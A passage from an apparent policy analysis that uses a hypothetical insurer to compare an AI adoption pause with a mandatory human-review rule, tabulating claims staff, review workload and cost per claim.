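The imaginary insurer shows how the two policies differ. The table assumes that adoption is complete, that people take an hour to decide a claim and 20 minutes to review one, and that a stronger model could decide 90,000 of the 100,000 claims. Before using AI, the firm needed about 56 people.

| Policy | Claims the model decides alone | Claims the model decides with human review | Claims people decide | Claims staff |
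|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 6 |
| Pause alone | 60,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 22 |
| Required review alone | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 22 |
| Both | 0 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 33 |

In this example, a pause and a review rule each save the same number of jobs, but they leave people with different kinds of influence. With only the pause, nobody looks at 60,000 of the decisions. The review rule alone has somebody look at every decision, but most of the staff no longer decide claims from scratch and will slowly lose the ability to judge the model. The rule also works only if reviewers actually examine the claims. At 1.2 seconds each, reviewing 90,000 claims takes 30 hours a year, and the firm again needs only 6 people.

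Over the first ten years, limits that halved the speed of adoption would affect the economy as a whole about as much as a permanent pause would, and after that they would affect it less. A government worried mainly about the use of AI in its own offices, or in hospital and court decisions, could reasonably start with limits on the authority given to AI systems, since it can adopt those without waiting for other countries.

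Doing both costs the most. Compared with the pause alone, the insurer would pay for 20,000 extra hours of work a year, or $600,000 at $30 an hour. If it passed that cost on, its customers would pay about $6 more per claim. In return, they could always reach a person who had read their file, and when the pause ended, the firm would still employ 33 people who knew how to decide a claim.
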